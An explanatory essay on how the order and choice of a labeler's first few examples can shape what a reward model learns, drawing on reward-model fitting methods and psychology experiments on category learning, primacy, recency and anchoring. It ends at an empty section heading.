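# How the first few examples a labeler sees shape the concept a reward model learns

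## What labelers and reward models do, and where early examples enter

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answers. It learns from the judgments of people called labelers, and it is supposed to give higher scores to outputs that people would judge better. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of current practice, describes the usual procedure for language models in three stages: labelers compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that score highly.

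Most reward models pool comparisons from many labelers. In a very large pool, the effect of which examples each labeler saw first has a good chance of averaging out. That is less likely in a small pool, and *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) treats even 1,000 comparisons as a shortage. Some systems now learn from a few hundred labels, or a dozen, often from one person. What such a system learns may depend on which examples that person saw first, as well as on what the person wanted.

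For example, an editor who maintains a company's help pages might want its chatbot to answer customers the way she does. She reads ten customer questions, each with two candidate answers, and picks the better one. A reward model trained on her ten picks then scores several thousand new answers, most of which she will never read.

### From picks to scores

Each of the editor's picks is a comparison, a record of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. She could have rated each response instead. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues at the software company Databricks had experts grade machine-written data-science notebooks from 1 (bad) to 3 (good) on nine aspects, each with a written rubric. The editor could also have marked each response pass or fail. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), researchers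 gave a language model a few reports marked pass or fail and told it to infer the standard behind the marks, then revise its grading checklists to match.

These formats collect different information. A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. A rating does, but only if the labeler uses the scale consistently from the first item to the last. A pass/fail mark depends on where she sets a single threshold. The formats can also contradict each other. Ghafouri and colleagues mention an old finding from psychology that people will choose A over B when asked directly, yet rate B higher.

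To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The probability that the labeler picks A over B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

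Fitting works in the other direction, from picks to scores. The model starts with more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the labeler's pick. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the editor picked A and 1.70 if she picked B. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total penalty over all ten comparisons, then repeats the process. The less likely a pick was under the current scores, the more it changes them.

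The formula uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose two responses score 101 and 100, and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The formula treats the two pairs identically, even though the rejected response to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the preferred response to the second. This is harmless when ranking responses to a single prompt, but not when somebody applies one cut-off to responses from many prompts.

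Systems vary a lot in how much the labels can adjust. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a study of robot learning, the score is a weighted sum of a few named features, such as a cup's distance from a laptop, and the labels determine the weights. Xu and colleagues keep a large language model frozen and train a small scoring layer on the 4,096 numbers it uses to represent each response. Ten choices between two responses carry at most ten bits of information, so most of how such a model scores a new response must come from something other than those choices.

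Other systems skip this kind of fitting. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a few labeled examples to shift a language model's internal activity. The researchers then ask the model whether a response meets the criterion and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

Developers can use the finished score as the reward in further training, to grade a system they have already built, or to rank candidate answers and keep the top one. Tao and colleagues tested their reward models by ranking 16 candidates per prompt. Any of these uses can spread a quirk of the ten picks well beyond them. If the editor's preferred answers happened to be longer, and the model learned to score answers by length, then keeping the top-ranked of 16 candidates will tend to give every customer the longest one.

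### Who works with so few labels

Personal reward models are the clearest case, since the user has to read something for every label. Xu and colleagues trained a model on real users' votes between chatbot answers, with 25 pairs per user, then adapted it to each new user with 12 labeled pairs. It ranked 81.0% of the new users' held-out pairs correctly, against 78.1% for a single model fitted to everybody. Results varied by two or three points between runs, and the method also used a large pool of unlabeled responses, so the benefit of the personal labels was modest. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) sets aside 50 pairs per new user for adaptation, on a collection of Reddit summaries.

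Small sets of examples also shape automated judges, which are language models that grade outputs in place of a person. Nosov and colleagues tuned theirs on about 50 expert-graded notebooks. On notebooks left out of the tuning, the average gap between judge and expert on the handling of missing data fell from 0.47 to 0.05 points on a three-point scale. The judge did not improve on data exploration, where the human graders disagreed most. This is a company's account of its own product, but the result fits a basic limit, which is that a judge cannot learn a standard from a small set of examples if the labelers don't share that standard.

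Advice on how many labels to collect varies widely. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, the documentation for a common tool, recommends at least 10 graded examples and suggests that good and bad examples each make up at least 30%. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, from the makers of an annotation tool, describes 100 to 200 labels as standard.

The numbers are similar in robotics. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee, using ten preference queries per task. In each query, a participant chose between two movements. The arm had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance to a nearby person. Such gaps are common because people can't attend to everything at once when showing a robot what to do.

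### Order for the labeler, order for the learner, and the draw

"It depends on which examples came first" can mean several things, and discussions of small label sets tend to run them together.

"Early" can refer to the order in which the labeler sees the items. Suppose she sees a pair about refunds at the start of her session, and this changes how she labels a pair about passwords an hour later. A change in labels caused only by the items' position is called an order effect. It is a primacy effect when early items influence labels more than later ones do.

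It can also mean which items got into the set at all, which matters even for a labeler whose standard never shifts, whatever the order. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had a language model write short programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic, and compared the grades with those of trained human assessors. In the collections used to develop and pilot the method, showing the model 16 human-graded passages per topic raised agreement by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of that gain came with the first four passages, one from each grade. Showing it three passages from the top of a keyword ranking made no reliable difference.

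In this result, "first four" refers to the smallest of several nested sets, not to the order in which examples were seen. The result supports the claim that a set's composition matters a great deal when labels are few. The researchers also picked the four passages knowing their grades, which nobody starting a labeling job can do.

The last way early examples could matter is through the order in which the learner processes labels that are already fixed. Order has no effect if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the program finds the single best set of weights, because the total penalty is a sum over the comparisons and is the same in any order. This isn't guaranteed for large networks trained step by step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a language model five times, changing only the order of the data. The final loss varied about as much as when only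 the random starting weights changed.

Language models that read labeled examples in a prompt are also sensitive to the order of those examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured accuracy for every combination of ten example sets and ten orderings. Swapping the whole set moved accuracy only about 14% more than reordering the same set did. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports much larger swings when models process many items at once, with at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangement for every model tested. Those arrangements placed items with different labels at chosen positions, so they are closer to a stress test than to an ordinary shuffle. None of these experiments used a reward model. They make it likely that learner order matters for judges that read their examples in a prompt, but they are weaker evidence about a small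 scoring layer fitted to convergence.

In the editor's case, one could change any of the three while holding the others fixed, but in working systems, changing one often changes another. If software stores her picks in the order she made them and pastes them into a prompt, labeler order and learner order are the same. If it chooses each new pair based on her previous answers, order also determines which pairs enter the set. The robot study worked this way, as does the method in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which updates its estimate of a new user's taste after each answer and then picks the comparison expected to leave the least uncertainty.

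Early examples can therefore reach the finished reward model by four routes:

- The editor may form her idea of a good answer around the first few pairs she reads.
- Those pairs may move the standard she applies to later ones, whether as a reference point or through criteria drift, a gradual change in what she is looking for.
- Her ten picks may fit several reward functions equally well (underspecification), much as the 270 small networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained on an ambiguous task nearly all agreed on familiar cases and split into different rules on new ones.
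- Where software selects the pairs, her first answers may determine which questions she ever gets.

### Intent and sampling accident

We can call any of this a distortion only if we have an idea of what the reward model should have learned. Intent is the standard the labeler would endorse after seeing a wide range of cases. A sampling accident is a feature of the learned reward that would be different if the labeler had seen other examples, or the same examples in another order.

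Suppose the editor cares about accuracy, and in eight of her ten pairs the more accurate answer was also longer. The model then scores longer answers higher. This is a sampling accident, because another ten pairs might well have shown no link between length and accuracy, in which case the model would not have learned to reward length.

The two terms don't cover every case. Perhaps the editor is swayed by a confident tone in any ten pairs she is shown, and would be embarrassed to learn it. She doesn't intend that preference, but a fresh draw won't remove it. A feature that appears in every draw may therefore still be one she would disown. Conversely, a lucky draw can match exactly what she wanted.

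A harder problem is that intent may be partly unformed when labeling begins. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much human feedback records preferences that people form on the spot, from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. They accept that most people probably do have a stable preference when one response is clearly better, so their doubt applies mainly to judgments of things like harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support. In two datasets, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The effect is large but ambiguous, because dropping labelers changes whose values are counted as well as how much noise there is.

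They also allow that a constructed preference can be worth learning from. Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and it is reasonable to fit a model to it. Signs of a firmer preference include giving the same answer later or when the question is worded differently.

This is why intent is defined as what the editor would endorse after seeing many cases, without assuming she has a finished standard at the first pair. Even so, there may be more than one standard that fits this definition. Carefully reviewing many answers might lead her to a different standard depending on which set she saw, and she would defend whichever one she reached. In that case, part of her intent comes from the early examples, and it would be premature to count all of their influence as error.

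## How people form a category from the first examples

If the editor's standard is only partly formed when she starts, the first few pairs she sees may help form it. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this for decades by showing people examples of an unfamiliar category one at a time, then testing what they think the category is.

In one set of five experiments, the category was a collection of lines. Participants watched the lines appear and reproduced them. In some sequences the lines grew longer, and in others they grew shorter. Participants then estimated the average length. Their estimates leaned toward the lines they had seen first, so they underestimated the average after a growing sequence and overestimated it after a shrinking one. Reversing a sequence doesn't change its average, so this is a primacy effect.

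The cause is less clear. People may pay less attention as a sequence goes on, or they may form an impression early and adjust it too little. A steady trend is also close to the worst case for anyone who overweights the early items. A shuffled queue has no trend, so its first few items differ from the rest only by chance. Primacy would still pull the editor's idea of a typical answer toward those items, but nobody could predict the direction.

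### Starting with typical examples

A good answer is harder to define than an average length because no single property makes an answer good. Elio and Anderson (1984), in *The effects of information order and learning mode on schema abstraction*, used categories that were hard to define for the same reason. Their participants learned to tell members of the Dolphin Club from members of the Koala Club by five traits: job, marital status, education, hobby and taste in music. Each trait had four possible values, none of which guaranteed membership. Most members of a club resembled a few common patterns, and some were more unusual.

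Participants studied four batches of 20 people, ten from each club. They guessed each person's club, and the computer told them whether they were right. After every batch they took a test without feedback. By the end everyone had studied the same 40 members of each club, so the groups differed only in how the experimenters had divided the members into batches:

- The representative group saw common and unusual members in their true proportions in every batch.
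- The narrow-first group began with a batch in which eight of the ten members of each club came from the most common type. Unusual members arrived later.
- The narrow-third group got the same kinds of batches as the narrow-first group, with the first and third swapped.

In the first experiment, with 45 students, the representative group finished last. Elio and Anderson had expected it to finish best, which seems reasonable, since a person who has only seen robins and sparrows should have trouble recognizing penguins as birds. The table gives accuracy on the final test in all three experiments.

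| Experiment and task | Representative | Narrow first | Narrow third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: classify only | 80% | 91% | 84% |
| 2: classify, and describe the clubs in writing | 84% | 86% | 83% |
| 3: classify only | 80% | 83% | not tested |
| 3: classify, and mark which traits matter | 87% | 77% | not tested |

The comparison between the narrow-first and narrow-third groups is the clearest evidence here that order matters, because only the position of the batches changed. The accuracy differences in the first experiment were not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Participants' judgments of how typical the club members were, a more sensitive measure, did differ significantly and also favored the narrow-first group.

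The second experiment repeated the first with 40 students and found no reliable effect. The main change was that participants wrote down what they thought determined membership after each test. Elio and Anderson suspected that this writing task had led people to look for rules and test them instead of simply taking in examples. They checked this in the third experiment, with 64 students. Starting with a narrow range of examples helped slightly when people only classified, but hurt when they also had to say which traits mattered.

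The reversal was statistically significant for both accuracy and typicality, but the effect is too small to support a strong conclusion. Among people who only classified, the advantage of starting narrow also shrank, from 11 points in the first experiment to 3 in the third. So it seems that the first batch can affect what people learn, and whether a narrow batch helps may depend on what people do with the examples.

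Each half of the result has a plausible mechanism. When similar members appear close together, a learner can pick up what they share without trying, and a pattern that fits the most common members will also classify most of the later ones. A learner who searches for rules in the same narrow batch will find many that fit, some by coincidence. The trait markings are consistent with this. Both analytic groups correctly identified about the same number of relevant traits (37.6 for narrow first and 36.2 for representative, out of a possible 80 over four batches), but the narrow-first group made more wrong attributions (13.3 against 9.0). Elio and Anderson knew of no model of category learning that predicted both halves.

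An editor who only clicks on the better answer is probably more like the students who classified without comment. If the labeling software prompts her for a written reason each time, she is more like the analytic students, and starting with a narrow set of examples may work less well for her.

### The same answers on old items, different answers on new ones

In the club experiments, the order of the examples affected how well people learned. It would be a bigger problem for a reward model if order changed what the labeler meant by the labels without changing the labels themselves. *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization* (Mezzadri, Reynaud-Bouret and colleagues, 2022) reports some evidence of this.

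In one study, 216 people were trained to sort nine figures into two categories. The figures were squares or circles, red or blue, big or small, striped or plain. Striped figures belonged to category A and plain ones to category B, with two exceptions: a small red striped square belonged to B, and a big red plain circle belonged to A. Some participants saw the figures that followed the rule before the exceptions (rule-based order). Others saw each figure next to the ones most like it (similarity-based order). Training continued until participants had sorted all nine correctly in three separate rounds or had run out of rounds.

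The rule-based order probably sped up learning a little. A comparison of the two orders alone gave p = 0.047, but an analysis that also accounted for the experiment's two other manipulations, including whether the categories alternated, gave p = 0.065.

After training, the people in both groups who had learned the categories did equally well on the nine familiar figures. They then sorted seven new figures, which had no correct answer. People trained in the rule-based order kept closer to the stripes rule, which best described the choices of 42% of them and 30% of the similarity-based group. Sorting by resemblance to familiar figures best described 30% of the rule-based group and 40% of the similarity-based group. The groups differed significantly in their average distance from the stripes rule (p = 0.034) but not in how people split into strategies (p = 0.39), so this is a modest shift in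 tendency at most.

Still, a small label set would hide this kind of difference. A reward model trained on both groups' labels for the nine familiar figures would receive nearly the same data from each group, even though the groups would disagree about new figures. Mezzadri and colleagues kept the same type of order in every round with feedback, so their result is about order throughout training, and the first few figures may have had no special role.

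Some people may be much more sensitive to the order of examples than others. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, distinguish rule learners, who look for a principle behind the examples, from exemplar learners, who remember the examples and judge new cases by resemblance. In one task they describe, people learn to predict one number from another, where the true relation is V-shaped. All the training examples come from near the bottom of the V, and everyone learns to predict well within that range. Outside it, rule learners extend the two arms upward, while exemplar learners keep predicting the low values they saw in training.

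In an earlier experiment that Herzog and Goldwater review, the order of examples greatly affected rule learners but had no effect on exemplar learners. Rule learners found the underlying relation when successive examples usually came from the same category, but relied on surface features when they usually came from different categories. This is probably because rule learners compare each example with the ones before it.

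Herzog and Goldwater then gave people five tasks designed to separate the two strategies and three tests of working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once. Performance on the strategy tasks reflected a common tendency that was unrelated to working memory. This tendency isn't necessarily fixed. They note that simple instructions can apparently switch people's strategy, and that some people change when their approach isn't working. Still, because people differ in this tendency, the average order effect in a group may be a poor guide to any one labeler.

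### When later examples weigh more

Experiments on cause and effect show that primacy can easily give way to recency, in which later items weigh more than earlier ones. *Exploring the influence of particle filter parameters on order effects* (Abbott and Griffiths, 2011) describes two studies that used the same 80 cases. For each case, participants learned whether someone had eaten a certain plant and whether an allergic reaction followed. The plant mostly seemed to cause the reaction in one half of the sequence and to prevent it in the other, so the evidence cancelled out overall.

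In the first study, participants rated the plant's effect once, at the end, from -100 (prevents the reaction) to 100 (causes it). Their average rating was 17.7 when the causal half came first and -5.5 when the preventive half did. This is a weak primacy effect, and it varied widely between people. In the second study, participants gave a rating after every ten cases. The more frequent ratings reversed the effect and made it larger, with an average of 58.4 when the causal half came last and -23.3 when the preventive half did.

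Studies of averaging show a similar pattern. *Number averaging behavior*, an older pair of experiments, found strong primacy when people estimated the average of a series only after it ended. When people instead keep a running estimate of the average length of lines, the most recent lines weigh most. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, a modeling paper, reports from a wider literature that recency tends to appear when people revise their opinion step by step or answer soon after the last item, and primacy when they answer after a longer delay.

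The editor judges each pair as it arrives, and in that respect her task looks more like the experiments that produced recency. Her first pairs may therefore not dominate, even though primacy is the better-known effect.

According to the review in *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025), extra demands on working memory make people's causal judgments depend more on recent evidence, perhaps because people need spare capacity to form an early hypothesis and hold on to it. The question people are asked also matters. In one experiment the paper cites, people asked how strong a cause was roughly averaged over everything they had seen, while people asked to predict the next outcome relied more on recent cases. Rottman and Zhang add that the effects of early and recent evidence are both usually subtle, and that people rarely seem to ignore half of the evidence.

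Nearly all of this evidence comes from sessions lasting minutes. Rottman and Zhang suggest that learning spread over days could shift judgments toward recency, since working memory can't hold an early hypothesis that long, and one of their earlier studies found hints of this. The finding that a delay before answering favors primacy seems to point the other way. Both could be true, because a gap between examples is different from a gap after the last one, but together they make it hard to predict whether early or recent examples would have more influence on an editor who labels a few pairs every morning for a month.

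Primacy and recency effects can be hard to tell apart. Gliozzi, Althaus and colleagues (2013), in *Primacy/recency effects in infant categorisation*, showed 104 ten-month-old infants eight drawings of invented animals that varied in features such as neck and leg length. Some sequences began and ended with moderate animals and others with extreme ones. The infants then saw an average animal beside an unusual one. Those who had seen moderate animals first and last looked longer at the unusual animal, a sign that it surprised them and that they had formed a category around the average. Infants who had seen extreme ones first and last showed no preference. This difference disappeared by the second test. Because the first and last animals were always of the same type, either could have caused it. A later experiment with infants of the same age indicated that the last animal was responsible.

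Researchers have had a similar dispute about adults' memory for the length of lines. When people reproduce a line they have just seen, they shift it toward some central length. Crawford (2019) discusses what that central length is. The original analysis of one data set placed it at the average of all the lines seen so far. A reanalysis of the same data found significant effects of the most recent lines and, in several versions, no reliable effect of the overall average.

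Categorization may also involve more than one kind of recency effect. Jones, Love and Maddox distinguish the effect of recent items on how the current item looks from the effect of recent answers on which category people choose. The first is close to contrast, in which an item looks better or worse because of its neighbors. It can change a label without changing the labeler's idea of the category.

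### Why order would not matter to an ideal learner

Some of these effects look irrational, and it helps to work out what a learner with unlimited memory and time would do. Such a learner would start with a set of hypotheses about the category and a prior probability for each. After seeing examples x1 to xn, the probability of a hypothesis h would be

P(h given x1, ..., xn) ∝ P(h) × P(x1 given h) × ... × P(xn given h)

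The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The order of the examples doesn't change the product, so it doesn't change the final probabilities, called the posterior. This holds as long as the learner treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

When a category may be changing, the latest examples are better evidence of what it is now, so a sensible learner should give them more weight. For example, an editor whose company has just changed its refund policy should rely more on recent examples. *Learning Myopia* cites some evidence that people adapt in this way, from experiments in which the recency effect changed when each outcome depended on the one before. But people often show order effects even when nothing has changed, and an ideal learner would not.

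Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, explain that the order of examples can affect how people learn a category because the ideal calculation, which doesn't depend on order, takes too much work. If learning a category means sorting examples into groups, four examples allow 15 different groupings, and ten allow 115,975. Nobody can keep track of so many, so people must use a shortcut, which may depend on order.

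John Anderson, who ran the club experiments with Elio, proposed one such shortcut in 1990. His learner keeps a single grouping of the examples. It assigns each new example to the most probable existing group, or to a new group if that is more probable, and never revisits the decision.

Four answers are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the editor reads one that is short and formal, one short and friendly, one long and formal, and one long and friendly. A group gets more weight if it already has many members, and if its members resemble the new answer:

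weight of joining = n × (a + 0.25)/(n + 0.5) × (b + 0.25)/(n + 0.5)

Here n is the number of answers in the group, a is how many match the new answer's length, and b is how many match its tone. The weight of starting a new group is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Sanborn and colleagues analyze this model, and the settings here were chosen to keep the example small.

The short formal answer comes first and forms a group by itself. The rest arrive in the order shown.

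| New answer | Join first group | Join second group | Start new group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, friendly | 0.139 | none yet | 0.125 | joins first group |
| Long, formal | 0.100 | none yet | 0.125 | starts second group |
| Long, friendly | 0.100 | 0.139 | 0.125 | joins second group |

The learner ends with a group of short answers and a group of long ones. If the middle two answers trade places, so that the long formal one comes second, it joins the short formal one by the same arithmetic, and the short friendly answer starts a new group. The learner then ends with a group of formal answers and a group of friendly ones. If the editor liked the first answer and wanted more like it, she would look for short answers after the first order and formal answers after the second.

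An ideal learner would reach the same posterior whatever order the answers came in. After weighing all 15 possible groupings, it would give the split by length and the split by tone a probability of 8.4% each. The most probable grouping, at 18.5%, puts all four answers together. The one-hypothesis learner commits fully to one of the two 8.4% splits, and which one depends only on the order of the answers.

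### Keeping a few hypotheses

Sanborn and colleagues propose a different shortcut, the particle filter. It keeps a fixed number of hypotheses, called particles, and updates them after each example. It chooses at random in proportion to the weights, whereas Anderson's learner always chooses the option with the largest weight. With a single particle and the first order above, the learner ends with the split by length 11.2% of the time and the split by tone 8.6%. Swapping the middle two answers also swaps these percentages. Order still matters, but much less than for Anderson's learner, and both figures approach 8.4% as the number of particles grows.

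Sanborn and colleagues conclude that a single particle describes human category learning well. This fits the intuition that a person usually has one idea of a category at a time, and that different people given the same sequence can end up with different ideas. But the evidence on the number of particles isn't decisive. When the models were given as much training as the human participants on one classic data set, their predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.95 for Anderson's method, 0.90 for one particle and 0.93 for a hundred.

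Abbott and Griffiths used the plant and allergy task to ask which kinds of particle filter produce which order effects. In their version each particle is a guess about how strongly the plant causes or prevents a reaction, and its weight rises or falls with each case. The results depended on what happened to guesses that were doing badly:

- When the filter only adjusted the weights and never dropped a guess, the two halves cancelled out and the final estimate was near zero.
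- When it replaced weak guesses with copies of strong ones after every case, it showed strong primacy. The first few cases eliminated nearly every guess on the other side, and none were left when the evidence turned.
- When it made copies less often but also varied them at random, new guesses could appear and the estimate followed the recent cases.

This could explain why asking people more often might reverse the effect. If having to give a rating makes people reconsider, they may generate new hypotheses and stop relying on those that survived the first few cases. Abbott and Griffiths reproduced the human pattern by adding a round of reconsideration every ten cases, but they also had to assume that people start out expecting causes to produce effects more than prevent them. They chose these settings after seeing the human results, and other settings would have given the opposite pattern,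 so the model shows that this mechanism could work but not that people use it.

The account suggests that an early example does lasting damage when it leads a labeler to stop considering an alternative. If she decides after three pairs that good answers are short, she may never ask whether they were good because they were direct.

### What a few similar examples imply

The size principle, formulated by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, specifies how much a few examples, such as three short answers, should tell a learner about a category. The answer depends on how someone chose the examples. Spencer, Perone and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, quote an example from word learning. Suppose a child hears the word "fep" for four dogs, all Dalmatians. If "fep" meant any dog, and the four were a random sample of feps, it would be a strange coincidence that they were all Dalmatians,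 so the child should suspect that the word means Dalmatian.

In general, if examples come at random from a category with N members, each member has a probability of 1/N of appearing. For n independent examples that all fit, the probability is

P(examples given category) = (1/N)^n

Smaller categories therefore gain on larger ones with every example that fits both.

Suppose a colleague hands the editor three good answers from an archive, and all three are short. "Good" might mean short and accurate, which covers 20 answers in the archive, or just accurate, which covers 100. Each example is five times as probable under the narrow meaning, so the three together favor it by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1. Even if the editor first thought the broad meaning was ten times as likely, she should now give the narrow one a probability of about 93%.

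But suppose the colleague had taken the same three answers from a folder of short ones, and then checked whether each was good. Short, accurate answers would pass under either meaning, so the examples can't help the editor distinguish between them, and the probability she gives the narrow meaning stays at about 9%.

Labelers usually compare pairs of answers that software draws from whatever the chatbot wrote, and nobody has selected them to represent the labeler's idea of a good answer. If the early winners are short, that may only be because most of the answers she saw were short. They are better evidence that she prefers short answers if she rejected longer ones that were just as accurate, and comparisons at least record what she rejected. A labeler who is still working out her own standard can also misjudge her own preferences by treating the first answers she sees as a fair sample of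 what she likes.

The size principle doesn't create an order effect, because it too is a product, which is the same in any order. For an ideal learner, one good long answer rules out "short and accurate" whether it comes first or last. The danger arises when a learner applies the size principle but remembers only one hypothesis. After three short answers, she has good reason to adopt the narrow meaning if they were a fair sample. If they weren't, she may have dropped the broad meaning by the time a good long answer arrives, and may treat that answer as an exception.

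### Learning a category without an answer key

In the club and stripes experiments, people learned a category that already existed. The experimenters knew the right answers and told participants when they were wrong. Knowing the answers also let them measure how much an unlucky order of examples misled people. A labeler instead applies her own standard, without anyone correcting her.

Early examples may matter more without corrections, because a mistaken first impression may last longer. But the editor has probably read thousands of customer emails, so ten more may do little to change her idea of a clear answer. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right about constructed preferences, early examples should have a larger effect on judgments she has rarely made, such as how much sympathy a chatbot should express when it refuses a refund.

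The experiments on lines and on infants are closer to labeling in that nobody told the participants what belonged to the category. However, the participants had no stake in what counted as typical, which makes the experiments less like labeling.

In Elio and Anderson's second experiment, some students started with a batch of unusually pure examples and found the later members puzzling. After the second batch, one wrote, "Koala Club is letting in a higher class of people now." The club's rules had not changed, but the student had to match an answer key, and so explained the misfit by deciding that the club had changed. An editor whose first impression stops fitting has no answer key, so she can change her mind about what a good answer is.

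## How earlier items move the standard for later ones

The editor may also keep the same idea of a good answer all morning and still label the same answer differently at nine and at eleven. Suppose she rates each answer from 1 to 5 and cares about accuracy and plain wording throughout. She has to decide how accurate and how plain an answer must be to earn a 4. Her idea of a good answer doesn't set that cut-off, and she may well base it on the answers she has just read.

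Earlier items can pull a later judgment toward them, which is called assimilation, or push it away, which is called contrast. Contrast makes a mediocre answer look good after a terrible one. Anchoring is a kind of assimilation in which an earlier value, usually a number, pulls a later judgment toward it. Contrast and anchoring can work against each other. If the editor starts by giving a poor answer a 2, the poor answer may make the next one look better, while the 2 may pull her next rating down.

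*How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* (Palmeri and Mack, 2015) describes a shortcut that could produce both assimilation and contrast. Suppose ten objects increase in size, with 1 to 5 in category A and 6 to 10 in category B. Someone who remembers only the previous object and its label can repeat the label when the new object looks similar and switch when it looks very different. This works well far from the boundary but badly near it. The person would label object 6 an A after seeing object 4, because the two look alike, and might also label it an A after seeing object 10, because those two look so different.

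People can even take their whole standard from the items they are judging. Palmeri and Mack report experiments in which experimenters told participants they had just seen dot patterns too briefly to notice, but had actually shown them none. The participants then sorted test patterns into members and non-members of the supposed category as accurately as people who had studied real members. Many of the test patterns resembled one another and the rest did not, so participants could probably guess what a member looked like by remembering a few recent ones.

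### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, gives a formula for contrast. As Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, explain, the theory assumes that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among them. With equal weight on the two parts, the formula is

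judgment = ½ × (s - lowest)/(highest - lowest) + ½ × (rank - 1)/(n - 1)

Here s is the quality of the answer, n is the number of answers in the set, and the rank counts up from the worst answer. Suppose the editor would score an answer's quality at 50 out of 100 if she could judge it in isolation. The table uses invented numbers to show how she would rate it in two sets. A judgment of 0 becomes a rating of 1, and a judgment of 1 becomes a rating of 5.

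| Quality of the answers in the set | Place in range | Place in ranking | Judgment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak: 10, 20, 30, 40, **50**, 90 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| Mostly strong: 10, **50**, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 2.4 |

After rounding, the same answer gets a 4 among mostly weak answers and a 2 among mostly strong ones. Both sets have the same best and worst answers, so the difference comes entirely from the answer's rank within each set.

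Order affects the editor's ratings, even though the formula doesn't depend on it, because she can only use the answers she has read so far. An answer with a quality of 50 gets a 5 if the first two had qualities of 10 and 20, because it is the best yet, but a 1 if they had qualities of 80 and 90, because it is the worst. After a hundred answers, one more can hardly change the ranking, and it changes the range only if it is a new extreme. The earliest ratings are therefore the least stable, and in a set of ten, most ratings are early. The editor's long experience with customer emails would steady her scale somewhat.

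### Arbitrary levels in a sensible order

Anchoring can shift a whole series of judgments while leaving their order intact. In the best-known demonstration, from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their US social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product for that amount, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

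Students with above-median numbers stated values 57% to 107% higher than the other students did. The table shows the average for the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

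Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the values are sensibly ordered but their overall level depends on an irrelevant number.

They explain it by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact value. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine. If her number gives a price of $25, which is within that range, she may say yes for no particular reason. She then treats that answer as a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so her later answers are consistent with her first.

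Ratings could work the same way. Suppose the editor could defend a 2, a 3 or a 4 for her first middling answer, and happens to give it a 4. Better answers must then get at least a 4, and similar ones will also get a 4. If she had started with a 2, her ratings might have been just as consistent but lower. A check for contradictions would find none in either case, so it wouldn't reveal the effect of the first rating. Asking her to rate some answers again might not reveal it either, because she could remember her first decision and repeat it.

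The arbitrary level matters when someone combines ratings from people who had different starting points. Students with the lowest numbers would pay $16.09 for the keyboard, and students with the highest would pay $26.18 for the trackball. If a data set contained only those two prices, the trackball would look like the better product, although nearly every student thought the opposite.

In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths, nine times, and often had to listen to the noise. People who had started with 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had started with 10 cents. The difference persisted as they heard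 more of the noise.

### How well the result has held up

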